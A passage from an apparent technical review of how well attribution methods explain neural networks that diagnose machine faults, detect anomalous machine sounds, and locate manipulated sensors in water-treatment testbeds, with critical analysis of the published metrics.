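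The second test used a real motor with weights attached to unbalance it. An imbalance pushes once per rotation, so the frequency of its vibration should follow the shaft's speed. The researchers trained one network on ordinary frequencies and another on orders, which are frequencies divided by the rotation rate. The first network reached an accuracy of 99.66%. On the frequency maps, Grad-CAM marked the lines that follow the shaft's speed, while LRP mostly marked resonances at constant frequencies. On the order maps, LRP clearly marked the first and second orders, and Grad-CAM became less informative.

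This reversal could come from the representation or from the network, since each representation had its own network. Mey and Neufeld also note that a further experiment would be needed to test whether accuracy holds when everything their LIME variant marks as irrelevant is removed.

### Does the network use the engineer's frequencies?

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, found a way to change the representation without changing the network. They convert a recording $x$ into its envelope spectrum $z$ and a remainder $r$, which together are enough to restore the recording exactly. They then put the reverse conversion in front of the trained network $f$:

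$$\tilde f(z; r) = f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\cos r\big)$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the envelope spectrum back into the envelope, and $\cos r$ restores the rapid ringing inside it, called the carrier. The combined network produces the same outputs as before, but an attribution method can now score envelope frequencies instead of time steps. Because $r$ stays fixed, the method gives the carrier no separate score, even if the network relies on it.

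Their score is the share of attribution that falls at the outer-ring fault frequency and ten harmonics, with a tolerance of 2% because the frequencies of real bearings deviate from the formula. This is relevance mass accuracy with a mask over frequencies. They use it to grade the network, whereas the studies in the earlier sections mostly used such scores to grade attribution methods.

The data came from test bearings at Paderborn University. The researchers trained three networks on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), then tested them on real damage and at a new speed of 900 rpm. The baseline was a simple rule that flagged a fault whenever enough of the envelope's energy lay at the expected frequencies. The table gives precision, then recall, counted here over recordings instead of time steps.

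| Model | Artificial damage | Genuine damage | Genuine damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | .992 / .999 | .988 / .956 | .994 / .581 |
| LSTM | .995 / .993 | .991 / .814 | .996 / .524 |
| Fully connected network | .980 / .996 | .958 / .639 | .487 / .462 |
| Envelope rule | .949 / .815 | .701 / .751 | .657 / .844 |

The three networks perform almost identically on artificial damage, but their attributions differ. For faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the convolutional network places the largest share of its attribution at the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Recall on genuine damage follows the same order. Decker and colleagues conclude that alignment with engineering knowledge can help to predict which network will perform well under new conditions.

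The result is useful because it separates networks that accuracy alone could not. But with only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The share of attribution in the marked bands is also hard to judge without a chance level. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, this bearing's outer-ring frequency is 76.32 Hz, so the marked bands cover roughly 200 Hz of an envelope spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz. An even spread of attribution would put about .006 of it there.

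All three networks scored much lower on faults that the envelope rule missed. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks use other signs to detect such faults. But part of the drop may come from the comparison itself, because the rule misses a fault precisely when little energy lies at the expected frequencies, and methods such as integrated gradients tend to give small scores to inputs close to their baseline.

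### Features with no place in time

*What about the Latent Space?* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) studies the general problem of latent features, which belong to the signal as a whole, such as its frequency or phase, and cannot be assigned to particular time steps. A workshop version, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, compares integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME on two kinds of simulated series. In the first kind, the class depends on a pattern at a known time, and in the second, on a latent property. The methods failed on the second kind.

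The journal study adds two network types and a maintenance dataset with known latent patterns. It lists integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and an attention mechanism as candidates for redesign. Decker's approach avoids redesign by converting the latent property into an ordinary input before the attribution method runs. But choosing the conversion requires assuming in advance what kind of feature matters.

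### One network explained in five domains

A simulation by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, shows how much depends on that choice. Each recording lasts 0.2 seconds and contains two trains of ringing knocks, plus noise as strong as the signal. One train is the same in every class and the other depends on the class:

| Component | Carrier | Knocks per second | Occurs in |
|---|---|---|---|
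| Shared | 1.5 kHz | 50 | all classes |
| Healthy | random, 1 to 4 kHz | random, 20 to 200 | healthy |
| Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 | fault 1 |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 | fault 2 |

In the known answer, the shared train should score zero, and both the presence of a fault's own train and the absence of the other fault's train should count in favour of that fault's class. Most of the masks described so far do not account for absence. In a fault 2 recording, a correct explanation gives a positive score to 2.5 kHz, where the recording contains only noise. A mask that covered only the fault's own train would count that score as a mistake.

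A convolutional network trained on the raw time steps classified 99.98% of the test recordings correctly. The researchers then explained this one network with SHAP in five domains. For a fault 1 recording, the results were as follows:

| Domain | What the map should mark for the fault's own train | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Time | knocks 10 milliseconds apart | no meaningful pattern |
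| Frequency | 2.5 kHz | the right carrier, but not the rate |
| Envelope | 100 Hz and its multiples | the right rate, but not the carrier |
| Time-frequency | a band at 2.5 kHz | the right carrier, more coarsely |
| Cyclic-spectral | 2.5 kHz combined with 100 Hz | both |

The network's cyclic-spectral map matches the planted logic, but an engineer who saw only the time map might conclude that the network had learned nothing sensible. Grad-CAM, which the researchers applied only in the time domain, also did poorly. They attribute both failures to the varying timing of the knocks.

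The cyclic-spectral domain is a grid with carrier frequency $f$ along one axis and modulation frequency $\alpha$ along the other. To compute it, one measures how the power in each narrow frequency band changes over time, and then takes the spectrum of those changes:

$$\mathrm{CS}(f, \alpha) = \int \big|\mathrm{STFT}(f, t)\big|^2\, e^{-i 2\pi \alpha t}\, dt$$

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) computes a separate spectrum for each short stretch of the signal. The grid helps even in this simple simulation, because the shared train of 50 knocks per second has a harmonic at 100 Hz, which is also the rate of fault 1. The two overlap in the envelope spectrum, but the grid separates them by carrier frequency.

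All of these judgements were made by eye, from one recording per class, although the simulation would have allowed a numerical score. The faults also differ in both carrier frequency and knock rate, so the network could use either to tell them apart, and the design doesn't show which it uses. Testing the trained network on a 2.5 kHz ringing at 125 knocks per second would show which one determines the class.

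The conversion also has a drawback. SHAP replaces some cells of the grid with values from other recordings, and the mixture can imply negative power at some moments, which no real signal has. The network may then respond to an unrealistic input, as it can in a perturbation test.

### Real bearings and a tone at 360 Hz

For the Case Western Reserve recordings, the bearing formulas give the modulation frequencies but not the carrier frequencies, so Chen and colleagues had to read the carriers from the recordings themselves. The outer-ring fault has carriers near 2.87 and 3.4 kHz, both modulated at 107.55 Hz. The inner-ring fault has carriers near 2.74 and 3.54 kHz, both modulated at 162.45 Hz. The network classified all the test recordings correctly.

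SHAP in the frequency domain gave both positive and negative scores to the region around 3.3 kHz, where the carriers of the inner-ring fault and the ball fault nearly coincide. The cyclic-spectral map separated the two faults by their rates. The researchers call the mixed scores incorrect, but SHAP would also give mixed scores if the network responded differently to neighbouring frequencies.

The strongest evidence for the healthy class is a steady tone at 360 Hz, which the study labels as the number of rolling elements times the shaft rate, with 12 elements. But the study's fault frequencies add up to 270 Hz, which requires nine elements, so the bearing's geometry does not predict a tone at 360 Hz. The tone is 12 times the shaft rate and six times the 60 Hz of the American mains supply, so it could come from the motor or its power supply. If so, the explanation has revealed a possible shortcut,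 where the network recognises healthy recordings partly by the conditions in which they were made.

A test with added noise points to another limit of judging by eye. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal, the network gave the correct outer-ring class a probability of only 33.66%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The map still faintly showed both outer-ring components, so an engineer could find it convincing despite the network's low confidence.

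The third dataset comes from a gearbox with worn, pitted and cracked gears. The known frequencies are the gears' rotation rates and the rate at which their teeth meet, 630 Hz. Several of these faults share a carrier or a modulation rate. For the cracked gear, the frequency map gave almost no weight to the expected carriers, while the cyclic-spectral map marked one of them strongly. The researchers again identified the expected components from the recordings first. They acknowledge that such evaluations rely on subjective judgement and call for measurable criteria.

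### Agreement with SHAP instead of the fault

The same group does report a number in Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, which uses the same simulation. SHAP is slow on a cyclic-spectral grid, which has thousands of cells. SHEP considers only two cases for each feature. It removes the feature from the complete recording, adds it to background recordings that contain none of the others, and averages the two changes in the output:

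$$\psi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\psi_i^{\text{remove}} + \psi_i^{\text{add}}\right)$$

For a fault 2 recording, removing features showed the importance of the 3.5 kHz train that was present, and adding features showed the importance of the missing 2.5 kHz train. Averaging the two results captured both trains, while two simpler methods that only mask or rescale features mostly missed the absent one. Judged by eye, SHEP therefore matched the planted logic.

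The reported number, however, is the cosine similarity between SHEP's map and SHAP's, where 1 means the two maps have the same shape. On the real bearings, most values exceeded .8, well above those of the two simpler methods. This measures how closely SHEP approximates SHAP, and the SHAP maps were estimates from five random orders. An error shared by both methods would raise the similarity.

With two features, SHEP's average is exactly the SHAP value. With more, repeated evidence causes errors, and a train of identical knocks contains a lot of it. Suppose any one of three features is enough for a classification. SHAP gives each a third of the credit. SHEP gives each a half, because removing one feature from the full set has no effect, while adding one to an empty set is enough for the classification. The credits then sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

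SHEP's advantage over SHAP is speed. At the finest setting timed, one cyclic-spectral map took 130 seconds with SHEP and 657 with SHAP. Grouping neighbouring cells into larger patches reduced SHEP's time to 3.4 seconds, but the largest patches merged the contributions of the two faults.

### Can the map itself choose the domain?

Engineers already know to use an envelope spectrum for bearings. For less familiar signals, Rezaei and Liu (2025) propose in *Explanation Space* to explain a network in several domains and choose the one with the sparsest map. They zero all inputs with non-negligible attribution and count how often the predicted class changes. On the engine noise in FordA, the class changed for 51% of recordings when integrated gradients was applied to time steps and 98% when it was applied to frequencies. The frequency map was also much sparser.

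The 51% may have little to do with the quality of the time map. Seven other methods scored between 51% and 57% in the time domain. If zeroing so many steps leaves the signal almost blank, the network probably assigns every recording to the same class. With two classes of similar size, that would change about half of the predictions. FordA also has no mask to show whether a sparse map is concentrated in the right place.

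Sparsity can also favour one kind of feature. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) uses synthetic signals that contain a short pattern, a dominant frequency or both. A steady tone appears as one tall peak in the spectrum, while a short pattern spreads over many small components. Methods that compare the input with a baseline favour the tall peak. When a signal contained both features, the tone could dominate even the explanation in the time domain. The paper also warns, as Turbé and colleagues did, that a network might not use the planted features.

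### A network that also predicts the fault frequency

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) objects to attribution maps altogether. It argues that a map provides no theoretical value to compare with, so an expert usually has to inspect it. This is a fair description of most of the studies above, but Decker and colleagues had already taken the reference value from the bearing formula and computed the match automatically.

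Their alternative, DENet, gives a network two extra outputs. One marks bursts of energy in the recording, which also occur in healthy bearings. The other predicts the characteristic frequency in hertz. Its training target is the theoretical frequency of the fault, or the shaft's rotation rate if the bearing is healthy. The researchers also stretch or compress some training recordings in time and adjust the target frequency to match, so that the network cannot memorise one frequency per class.

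In use, the system compares the predicted frequency with the theoretical one for the class the network has chosen. For the Paderborn bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the theoretical frequencies are 76.32 Hz for outer-ring faults and 123.68 Hz for inner-ring faults. The average prediction errors were 1.26 Hz and 12.35 Hz respectively. A second dataset mixes three speeds, which makes it harder to memorise one frequency per class. The average error on that dataset was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best single guess per class. The extra outputs did not measurably reduce accuracy.

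The network can hardly be predicting the frequency by timing the knocks, because a Paderborn segment lasts 16 milliseconds, long enough for only 1.2 intervals between outer-ring knocks. Chen and colleagues presume that it estimates the frequency from other signal traits that vary with fault type and speed, such as how quickly the ringing fades. In that case, the predicted frequency is partly another prediction of the fault class, converted to hertz.

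The gap between predicted and theoretical frequency detected errors less well than the network's ordinary confidence. On Paderborn, the area under the ROC curve was .970 for the gap and .983 for confidence. On the mixed-speed data, it was .871 and .969. Combining the two signals barely improved these figures.

The gap identified some errors that confidence did not. Among Paderborn fault diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, 7 of the 905 with a gap above 10 Hz were wrong, compared with 7 of the 15,960 with a smaller gap. An engineer reviewing all 905 would look at about 129 recordings for each error found.

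The check cannot show which part of the signal led to the diagnosis, because the frequency is a separate output that shares most of the network with the classifier. It also covers only fault diagnoses, so it did not apply to the 182 faulty Paderborn recordings that the network labelled as healthy. The two outputs can also be wrong together. For most of the misclassified inner-ring faults, the predicted frequency had moved towards the shaft's rotation rate, the value that the network had learned for a healthy bearing.

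## Machine sounds: comparing explanations with what the model uses

Studies that score an attribution against a known fault mostly rely on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Only the fault distinguishes faulty recordings from healthy ones.
2. The model labels new recordings accurately.
3. Therefore the model uses the fault.
4. Therefore a good attribution marks the fault.

Baer cautiously infers that an accurate model "likely relies on" the planted feature if that feature is the only difference between the classes. Each step of this inference can fail, and sound recordings provide some of the clearest examples. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inference by measuring which parts of a machine's sound the model reacts to and comparing the attributions with those parts instead of with the fault.

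### Accurate models that need little or nothing of the fault

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) joined drum hits into sequences of ten and trained a network to count the kick drums, which it did with 97% accuracy. Their mask covered each kick in full, but a kick is loudest at impact and fades quickly, so much of the masked stretch is nearly silent. When the researchers kept only the first quarter-second of each kick in the mask, the best method's area under the ROC curve rose to almost 1. Under the full mask, attributions had been penalised for leaving out near-silence. A map of a network that reads a level shift at its edges would be penalised in the same way. The order of the methods stayed the same, so the full mask was still good enough for ranking them.

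High accuracy did not predict a good match with the mask either. A second network detected the spoken word "little" with only 82% accuracy, yet on the recordings it classified correctly, every explanation method scored almost 1 against a mask covering the full word. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the network needed the whole word to distinguish it from all the other words.

A model can also be accurate without using the intended signal. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a result by Liu and colleagues, who detected Alzheimer's disease in a collection of speech recordings with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. Recording conditions probably revealed the diagnosis. Bolaños and colleagues deliberately created such a shortcut by adding a cough to every "happy" utterance in a set of emotional speech. The area under the ROC curve for happiness rose from .761 to .943,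 even though the resulting model was worse.

Testing on held-out data can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut is absent from those data. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) altered a single point in each training series so that it indicated the series' class, and left the test series unchanged. The network's error on the test series rose sharply. If the test series had contained the same kind of altered point, accuracy would have looked excellent.

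Factory recordings can contain such shortcuts too. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded a sheet-metal press in normal and defective settings at different speeds, such as 80 and 225 strokes per minute. Parts of the signal change with the speed, and a classifier can learn those parts instead of the defect. The researchers marked them to create a mask of regions the model should *not* use, and penalized attribution to those regions during training. After such training, an attribution map that avoids the masked regions is by itself weak evidence that the model ignores them, because the training acts directly on the map. Good performance on recordings where speed and defect aren't linked is stronger evidence.

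### A sensor that records no fault but still matters

An attribution map can fail to match the fault mask even when the model is right about the fault and the attribution method makes no mistake. This can happen when the model uses a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical link to the class but improves the prediction by helping to remove noise from another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two inputs that translates easily to a pump. One sensor sits on the pump and records the fault plus the hum of a compressor next door. The other sits on the floor and records only the hum. With $y$ = +1 for a faulty pump, −1 for a healthy one, and $h$ for the hum,

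$$x_{\text{pump}} = y + h, \qquad x_{\text{floor}} = h, \qquad f(x) = x_{\text{pump}} - x_{\text{floor}} = y$$

Subtracting one reading from the other recovers the class perfectly. If the hum varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2, the pump sensor alone gives 69% accuracy and the floor sensor alone gives 50%, no better than guessing.

When the pump is healthy and the hum is at 3, the sensors read 2 and 3, and the model correctly returns −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the pump sensor +2 and the floor sensor −3. The fault can appear only in the pump sensor, so the mask covers that one, and the relevance mass accuracy (using absolute values) is 2/5 = .40. This is below the chance level of .50, which an even split would score, even though the model is perfect and the attribution is exact.

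A perturbation test doesn't help. Setting the floor sensor to zero changes the output from −1 to +2, so the model classifies the healthy pump as faulty. Over many recordings, zeroing the floor sensor raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and zeroing the pump sensor raises it to 5. By this test, the two sensors are almost equally important.

The floor sensor can even get the larger weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed two channels whose correlations with the class were .83 and .04. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output had a correlation of .92 with the class.

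Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all credit the suppressor in their example. For SHAP, the amount depends on how the method replaces a hidden sensor's value. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing it regardless of the other values and replacing it with what the visible values suggest, and note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. For the healthy pump, the first rule gives +2 to the pump sensor and −3 to the floor sensor, as integrated gradients did. The second gives −.27 and −.73, so the floor sensor gets the larger score in absolute value under both rules. On larger linear datasets with known answers, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly because they also credited suppressors.

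Pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. The pump sensor scores 1 and the floor sensor scores 0. These scores would help an engineer find the fault, but if the engineer unplugged the floor sensor because of its zero, accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an attribution should be non-zero only for inputs with a statistical link to the target, because people take a non-zero attribution to mean there is such a link. They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. The pump model needs the floor sensor, but only to make its output independent of what that sensor records. Their criticism of perturbation tests is fair if the aim is to find the fault, but if the aim is to learn which inputs the model depends on, it is correct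 to credit the floor sensor.

Suppressors can also occur along the time axis. Haufe and colleagues mention a classifier that subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it. The earlier activity holds no information about the class but gets a large weight. A network that compares a fault with the normal signal just before it would also give weight to that signal, so its map would extend outside the mask.

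The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues could not reveal the problem between sensors because its sensors have independent backgrounds, whereas sensors on a real machine share hum, temperature and load.

### What a localisation score can tell apart

The table shows what to expect from a localisation score, depending on whether the model relies on the fault and whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

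| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the fault | high, unless the model needs only part of the fault or uses other inputs to cancel noise | usually low, but high if the method favours conspicuous shapes and the fault is one |
| Model relies on something else | low | usually low, but high if the method favours conspicuous shapes and the fault is one |

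A low score rules out none of the four cases, and a high score rules out only the one where the explanation is faithful but the model relies on something other than the fault.

Methods other than guided backpropagation may also favour conspicuous shapes. *Feature salience* (2026) tested attributions on images with no watermark, a translucent watermark tied to the class, or one placed at random. The attributions behaved much like simple edge detectors, following what stood out in the image more than what the network had learned. The watermarks also received much less attribution when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers, although the images showed the same thing.

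The score becomes informative once there is separate evidence about the model or the method. Using it to compare attribution methods requires evidence that the network relies on the fault, and accuracy is weak evidence of that. A more direct test is to change part of the input and record the effect on the output.

### Fourteen machines and five frequency bands

Buck and colleagues made this comparison using the DCASE 2023 Task 2 dataset, a public collection of noisy machine recordings. It has 1,000 normal training recordings and 200 test recordings for each of 14 machine types, including fans, gearboxes, valves and toy trains. The model, a published anomaly detector, turns a spectrogram, which shows loudness by time and frequency, into a short list of numbers. Its anomaly score is the distance between that list and the lists for normal recordings.

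For each test recording, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map over the spectrogram, and average it within each of five bands, from 0–1,600 Hz up to 6,400–8,000 Hz.
2. Set one band to zero and record how far the anomaly score $s$ moves: $\Delta_b = |s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } b})|$. Repeat for the other bands.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the attributions and the changes.

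A correlation of 1 means that the method ranks the bands exactly as the model's reactions do. The table shows the results for five of the machines and the overall result.

| Machine | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | .976 | .389 | .239 | .292 |
| Grinder | .827 | .949 | .577 | .383 |
| Toy car | .878 | .480 | .922 | .225 |
| Toy train | .961 | .380 | −.253 | .509 |
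| Valve | .726 | .353 | .209 | .751 |
| All 14 | .884 | .530 | .536 | .400 |

Occlusion has the highest overall correlation and ranks first on nine of the 14 machines. Integrated gradients have moderate correlations, between .35 and .60 on every machine except the grinder. Grad-CAM's correlations range from −.253 to .922, so its overall correlation doesn't represent most machines well. Grad-CAM ties with integrated gradients overall only because the averaging method gives extra weight to correlations near 1. With a plain average, integrated gradients score higher, .49 to .44.

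The reported p-values are hard to make sense of. SmoothGrad's correlation of .090 on the bandsaw has a p-value of .000, while integrated gradients' correlation of .595 on a toy railway has a p-value of .861. With equal numbers of recordings, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value.

### A reference that works like occlusion

The reference tests whole bands in the same way that occlusion tests small patches. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this favors occlusion and explains part of its lead. They still recommend perturbation methods as currently the most reliable for such models, which is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. When Menadjiev and colleagues graded explanations of synthetic signals using two kinds of replacement, the method that scored best in each test failed the other. Replacing a band with the same band from another normal recording would be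 a useful second test here.

Setting a band to zero creates an anomaly of its own, because no real machine is completely silent between 1,600 and 3,200 Hz. The anomaly score may rise because of the gap, or fall because the band contained the unusual sound. $\Delta_b$ is an absolute value, so it does not distinguish a rise from a fall.

Loudness could also produce some of the agreement. Zeroing a loud band changes the input more than zeroing a quiet one, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero tend to assign larger attributions to loud regions. Buck and colleagues observed that all four methods concentrated on the low and middle frequencies, where these machines are loudest. They compared only the four attribution methods and did not include a ranking of the bands by loudness alone, which would show how much correlation is possible without looking at the model.

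It is also unclear which model produced the reference. According to the overview of the procedure, the researchers retrained the detector without each band in turn, but the detailed description mentions only zeroing the band in each test recording. The difference matters because a retrained detector can learn to compensate by using the remaining bands.

A separate experiment did use retraining, and measured how well the detector separates anomalous from normal recordings. These are the mean areas under the ROC curve, for two groups of machines:

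| Removed band | Development machines | Evaluation machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | .735 | .720 |
| 0–1,600 Hz | .630 | .675 |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | .680 | .689 |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | .710 | .709 |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | .709 | .669 |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | .768 | .690 |

Removing the lowest band hurts the detector most on the development machines, but on the evaluation machines, removing the 4,800–6,400 Hz band hurts it slightly more. Buck and colleagues' conclusion that the lowest band consistently matters most therefore holds only for the development machines. Removing the highest band improves the detector on the development machines, so a band can influence a model by making it worse. A faithful attribution should still mark such a band.

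### Bird outlines as time series

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also compute the reference from the model, but they prepare the model for the damage. They use the features that influence the model's prediction as their standard, rather than those that determine the true label.

They start from computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, where the combination of parts determines the species. To get a time series, they reduce the bird to a silhouette, follow its outline and record the distance of each point from the centre. This gives up to 1,251 steps. The importance of a part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output when the researchers remove that part from the picture and trace the outline again:

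$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unfamiliar input, which avoids the main weakness of zeroing a frequency band. However, removing the wings changes the length of the outline. The researchers keep the centre fixed so that the distances stay comparable, but points further along the outline may still move to other time steps, and the classifier could react to that shift.

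The table compares five methods with this reference. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and RISE averages the model's outputs over many random masks. Similarity is the overlap between two maps and is 1 if they are identical. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for a perfect match.

| Method | Similarity | Area under ROC curve | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | .522 | .709 | .790 |
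| LIME | .442 | .646 | .907 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | .424 | .490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | .386 | .490 | 1.784 |
| Kernel SHAP | .007 | .500 | 5.315 |

RISE is best on all three measures, and Kernel SHAP is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that Kernel SHAP fails because it treats every time step as a separate feature, and that their small background set may have worsened its results.

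The similarity scores need to be compared with chance. If the important parts filled 45% of the outline evenly, a flat map would have a similarity of .45 and a divergence of .80, close to the figures for LIME and RISE. The same map would have an area under the ROC curve of .50, so that measure is better evidence that these two methods perform above chance.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only .63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a model's reactions are well defined even when its answers are wrong. That is true for a test of faithfulness, but it also means that a method can get a perfect score for explaining a wrong answer.

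When the same framework is applied to tabular data, a different method, the plain gradient, scores best. The researchers lower one of three inputs by a hundredth of its range and use the change in the output as the reference. The gradient reaches a similarity of .980, compared with .642 for integrated gradients and .560 for LIME. But the change in output after a tiny step is almost the definition of a gradient, so this reference favours the gradient for the same reason that the machine-sound reference favours occlusion.

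### The model's reactions and the machine's fault

A reference computed from the model can show that changing part of the input alters that model's output, but not that the part contains the fault. If a classifier for the metal press had learned the stroke rate, removing the speed-dependent parts would change its output, and an attribution that marked those parts would score highly. The pump's floor sensor would also get a high reference value.

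Bolaños and colleagues got conflicting results from the two kinds of measure on their drum recordings. SHAP was the best method when they removed the highest-scored segments and recorded the change in the output, but the worst when they compared the maps with the positions of the kicks.

With both a mask and a reference from the model, one could in principle separate the four cases in the table above. Comparing the reference with the mask would show whether the model reacts to the fault, and comparing the attribution with the reference would show whether the explanation is faithful. The machine-sound recordings allow only the second comparison, because they are labelled only "normal" or "anomalous", without the frequencies of the unusual sound. Buck and colleagues propose that future work check the maps against known fault signatures, such as harmonics and sidebands, but this would require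 much narrower bands. For the Case Western Reserve bearing, the lowest band alone would contain the outer-ring knock rate of 107.55 Hz and its multiples up to the fourteenth, along with most of the motor's hum.

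## Water and chemical plants: finding the manipulated sensor

Unlike the machine-sound recordings, the data from two test water plants in Singapore include a record of where the fault lies, because researchers attacked the plants and logged which component they manipulated and when. The ground-truth mask therefore marks sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that the control system operates) instead of time steps or frequencies. The mask shows what an operator should check first after an alarm.

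### Two test plants and a simulation

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working plant that purifies about 19 litres of water per minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran it continuously for 11 days and logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second (*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, 2017). The plant operated normally for seven days. During the other four, the researchers attacked it by intercepting messages on its network and replacing sensor readings with false ones.

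One attack raised the level reading of a tank to 1,100 millimetres. The controller responded as if there were an oversupply and kept pumping water out, so the real level fell. Only one reading was false, but both the pump and the tank behaved abnormally. These effects can also last much longer than the attack. After a 12-minute attack on LIT101, the level sensor of the first tank, the readings took nearly two hours to settle. Some attacks were only ten minutes apart, so the plant may still have been recovering from one when the next began.

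Goh and colleagues report 36 attacks on the SWaT plant, while *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page by iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, lists 41. iTrust also runs a water distribution testbed, WADI. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the recording covers 123 sensors and actuators over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. iTrust later removed some readings from periods when the testbed was unstable.

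The third plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, is a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control variables. Engineers have used it since 1993 to test control methods. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) moved one component in each 40-hour run two, three or five standard deviations from its normal mean and let the simulator calculate how the rest of the plant responded. Of 100 runs, 11 triggered an emergency shutdown and produced no data.

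There are 156 manipulations in total: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and one from each of the remaining 89 runs. The two water plants have more manipulations than attacks because some attacks change several components at once. In such an attack, only one component can rank first, so even a perfect method could not rank every manipulated component first.

### From prediction error to an alarm

The detectors learn only from normal operation. At each time step, a typical one takes the last 50 readings of all $d$ components and predicts the next reading of each. It then compares the prediction $\hat x_j$ with the actual reading $x_j$ and raises an alarm if the average squared error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

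$$e_j = (x_j - \hat x_j)^2, \qquad \text{alarm if } \ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} e_j > \tau$$

For their neural networks, Fung and colleagues set $\tau$ so that only one in 2,000 time steps of held-out normal data would exceed it. Such a threshold can produce many false alarms when normal behaviour changes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set thresholds that should have flagged about 1% of normal operation. On the SWaT test recording, four of their five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of the time steps labelled normal. They used different detectors and combined the errors differently, so these rates do not apply to Fung and colleagues' 2024 study. But Fung and colleagues count a manipulation as detected if the error exceeds the threshold at any point during it. An alarm that was already on when the attack began would therefore count as an immediate detection,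 and the largest errors could then come from components unrelated to the attack.

The simplest way to locate the manipulation is to sort the components by their errors $e_j$, which requires no attribution method. But a component that reacts to a manipulation can have a larger error than the manipulated one. For example, if a false tank level keeps a pump running, the flow sensor behind the pump may have the largest error.

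Attribution methods score the detector's inputs instead, so in principle they can trace the unexpected flow back to the tank level. Fung and colleagues concentrate on three: saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA. Their saliency map multiplies each reading by the gradient of the total error with respect to that reading. They use SHAP and LEMNA to explain only the prediction with the largest error. LEMNA, designed for security software, resembles LIME but fits a more flexible model to the detector's responses.

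### The right component seldom comes first

Sorting components by error had looked promising. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on SWaT. According to Fung and colleagues, Kravchik and Shabtai located eight of ten attacks from the one to four components with the largest errors. They did not test the dataset's other attacks this way.

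Fung and colleagues measure success over all detected manipulations with AvgRank. If the manipulated component in case $i$ has position $\text{rank}_i$ in a list of $d_i$ components, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{AvgRank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{rank}_i}{d_i}$$

Lower values are better, and a random order gives about .5. A value of .187 means roughly tenth place among SWaT's 51 components but 23rd among WADI's 123. The table shows results for sorting components by their error at the moment of the alarm, for four of the five detectors. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler.

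| Detector | Detected, of 156 | Right component first | Right component in top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 128 | 8% | 35% | .383 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% | .187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | .141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | .171 |

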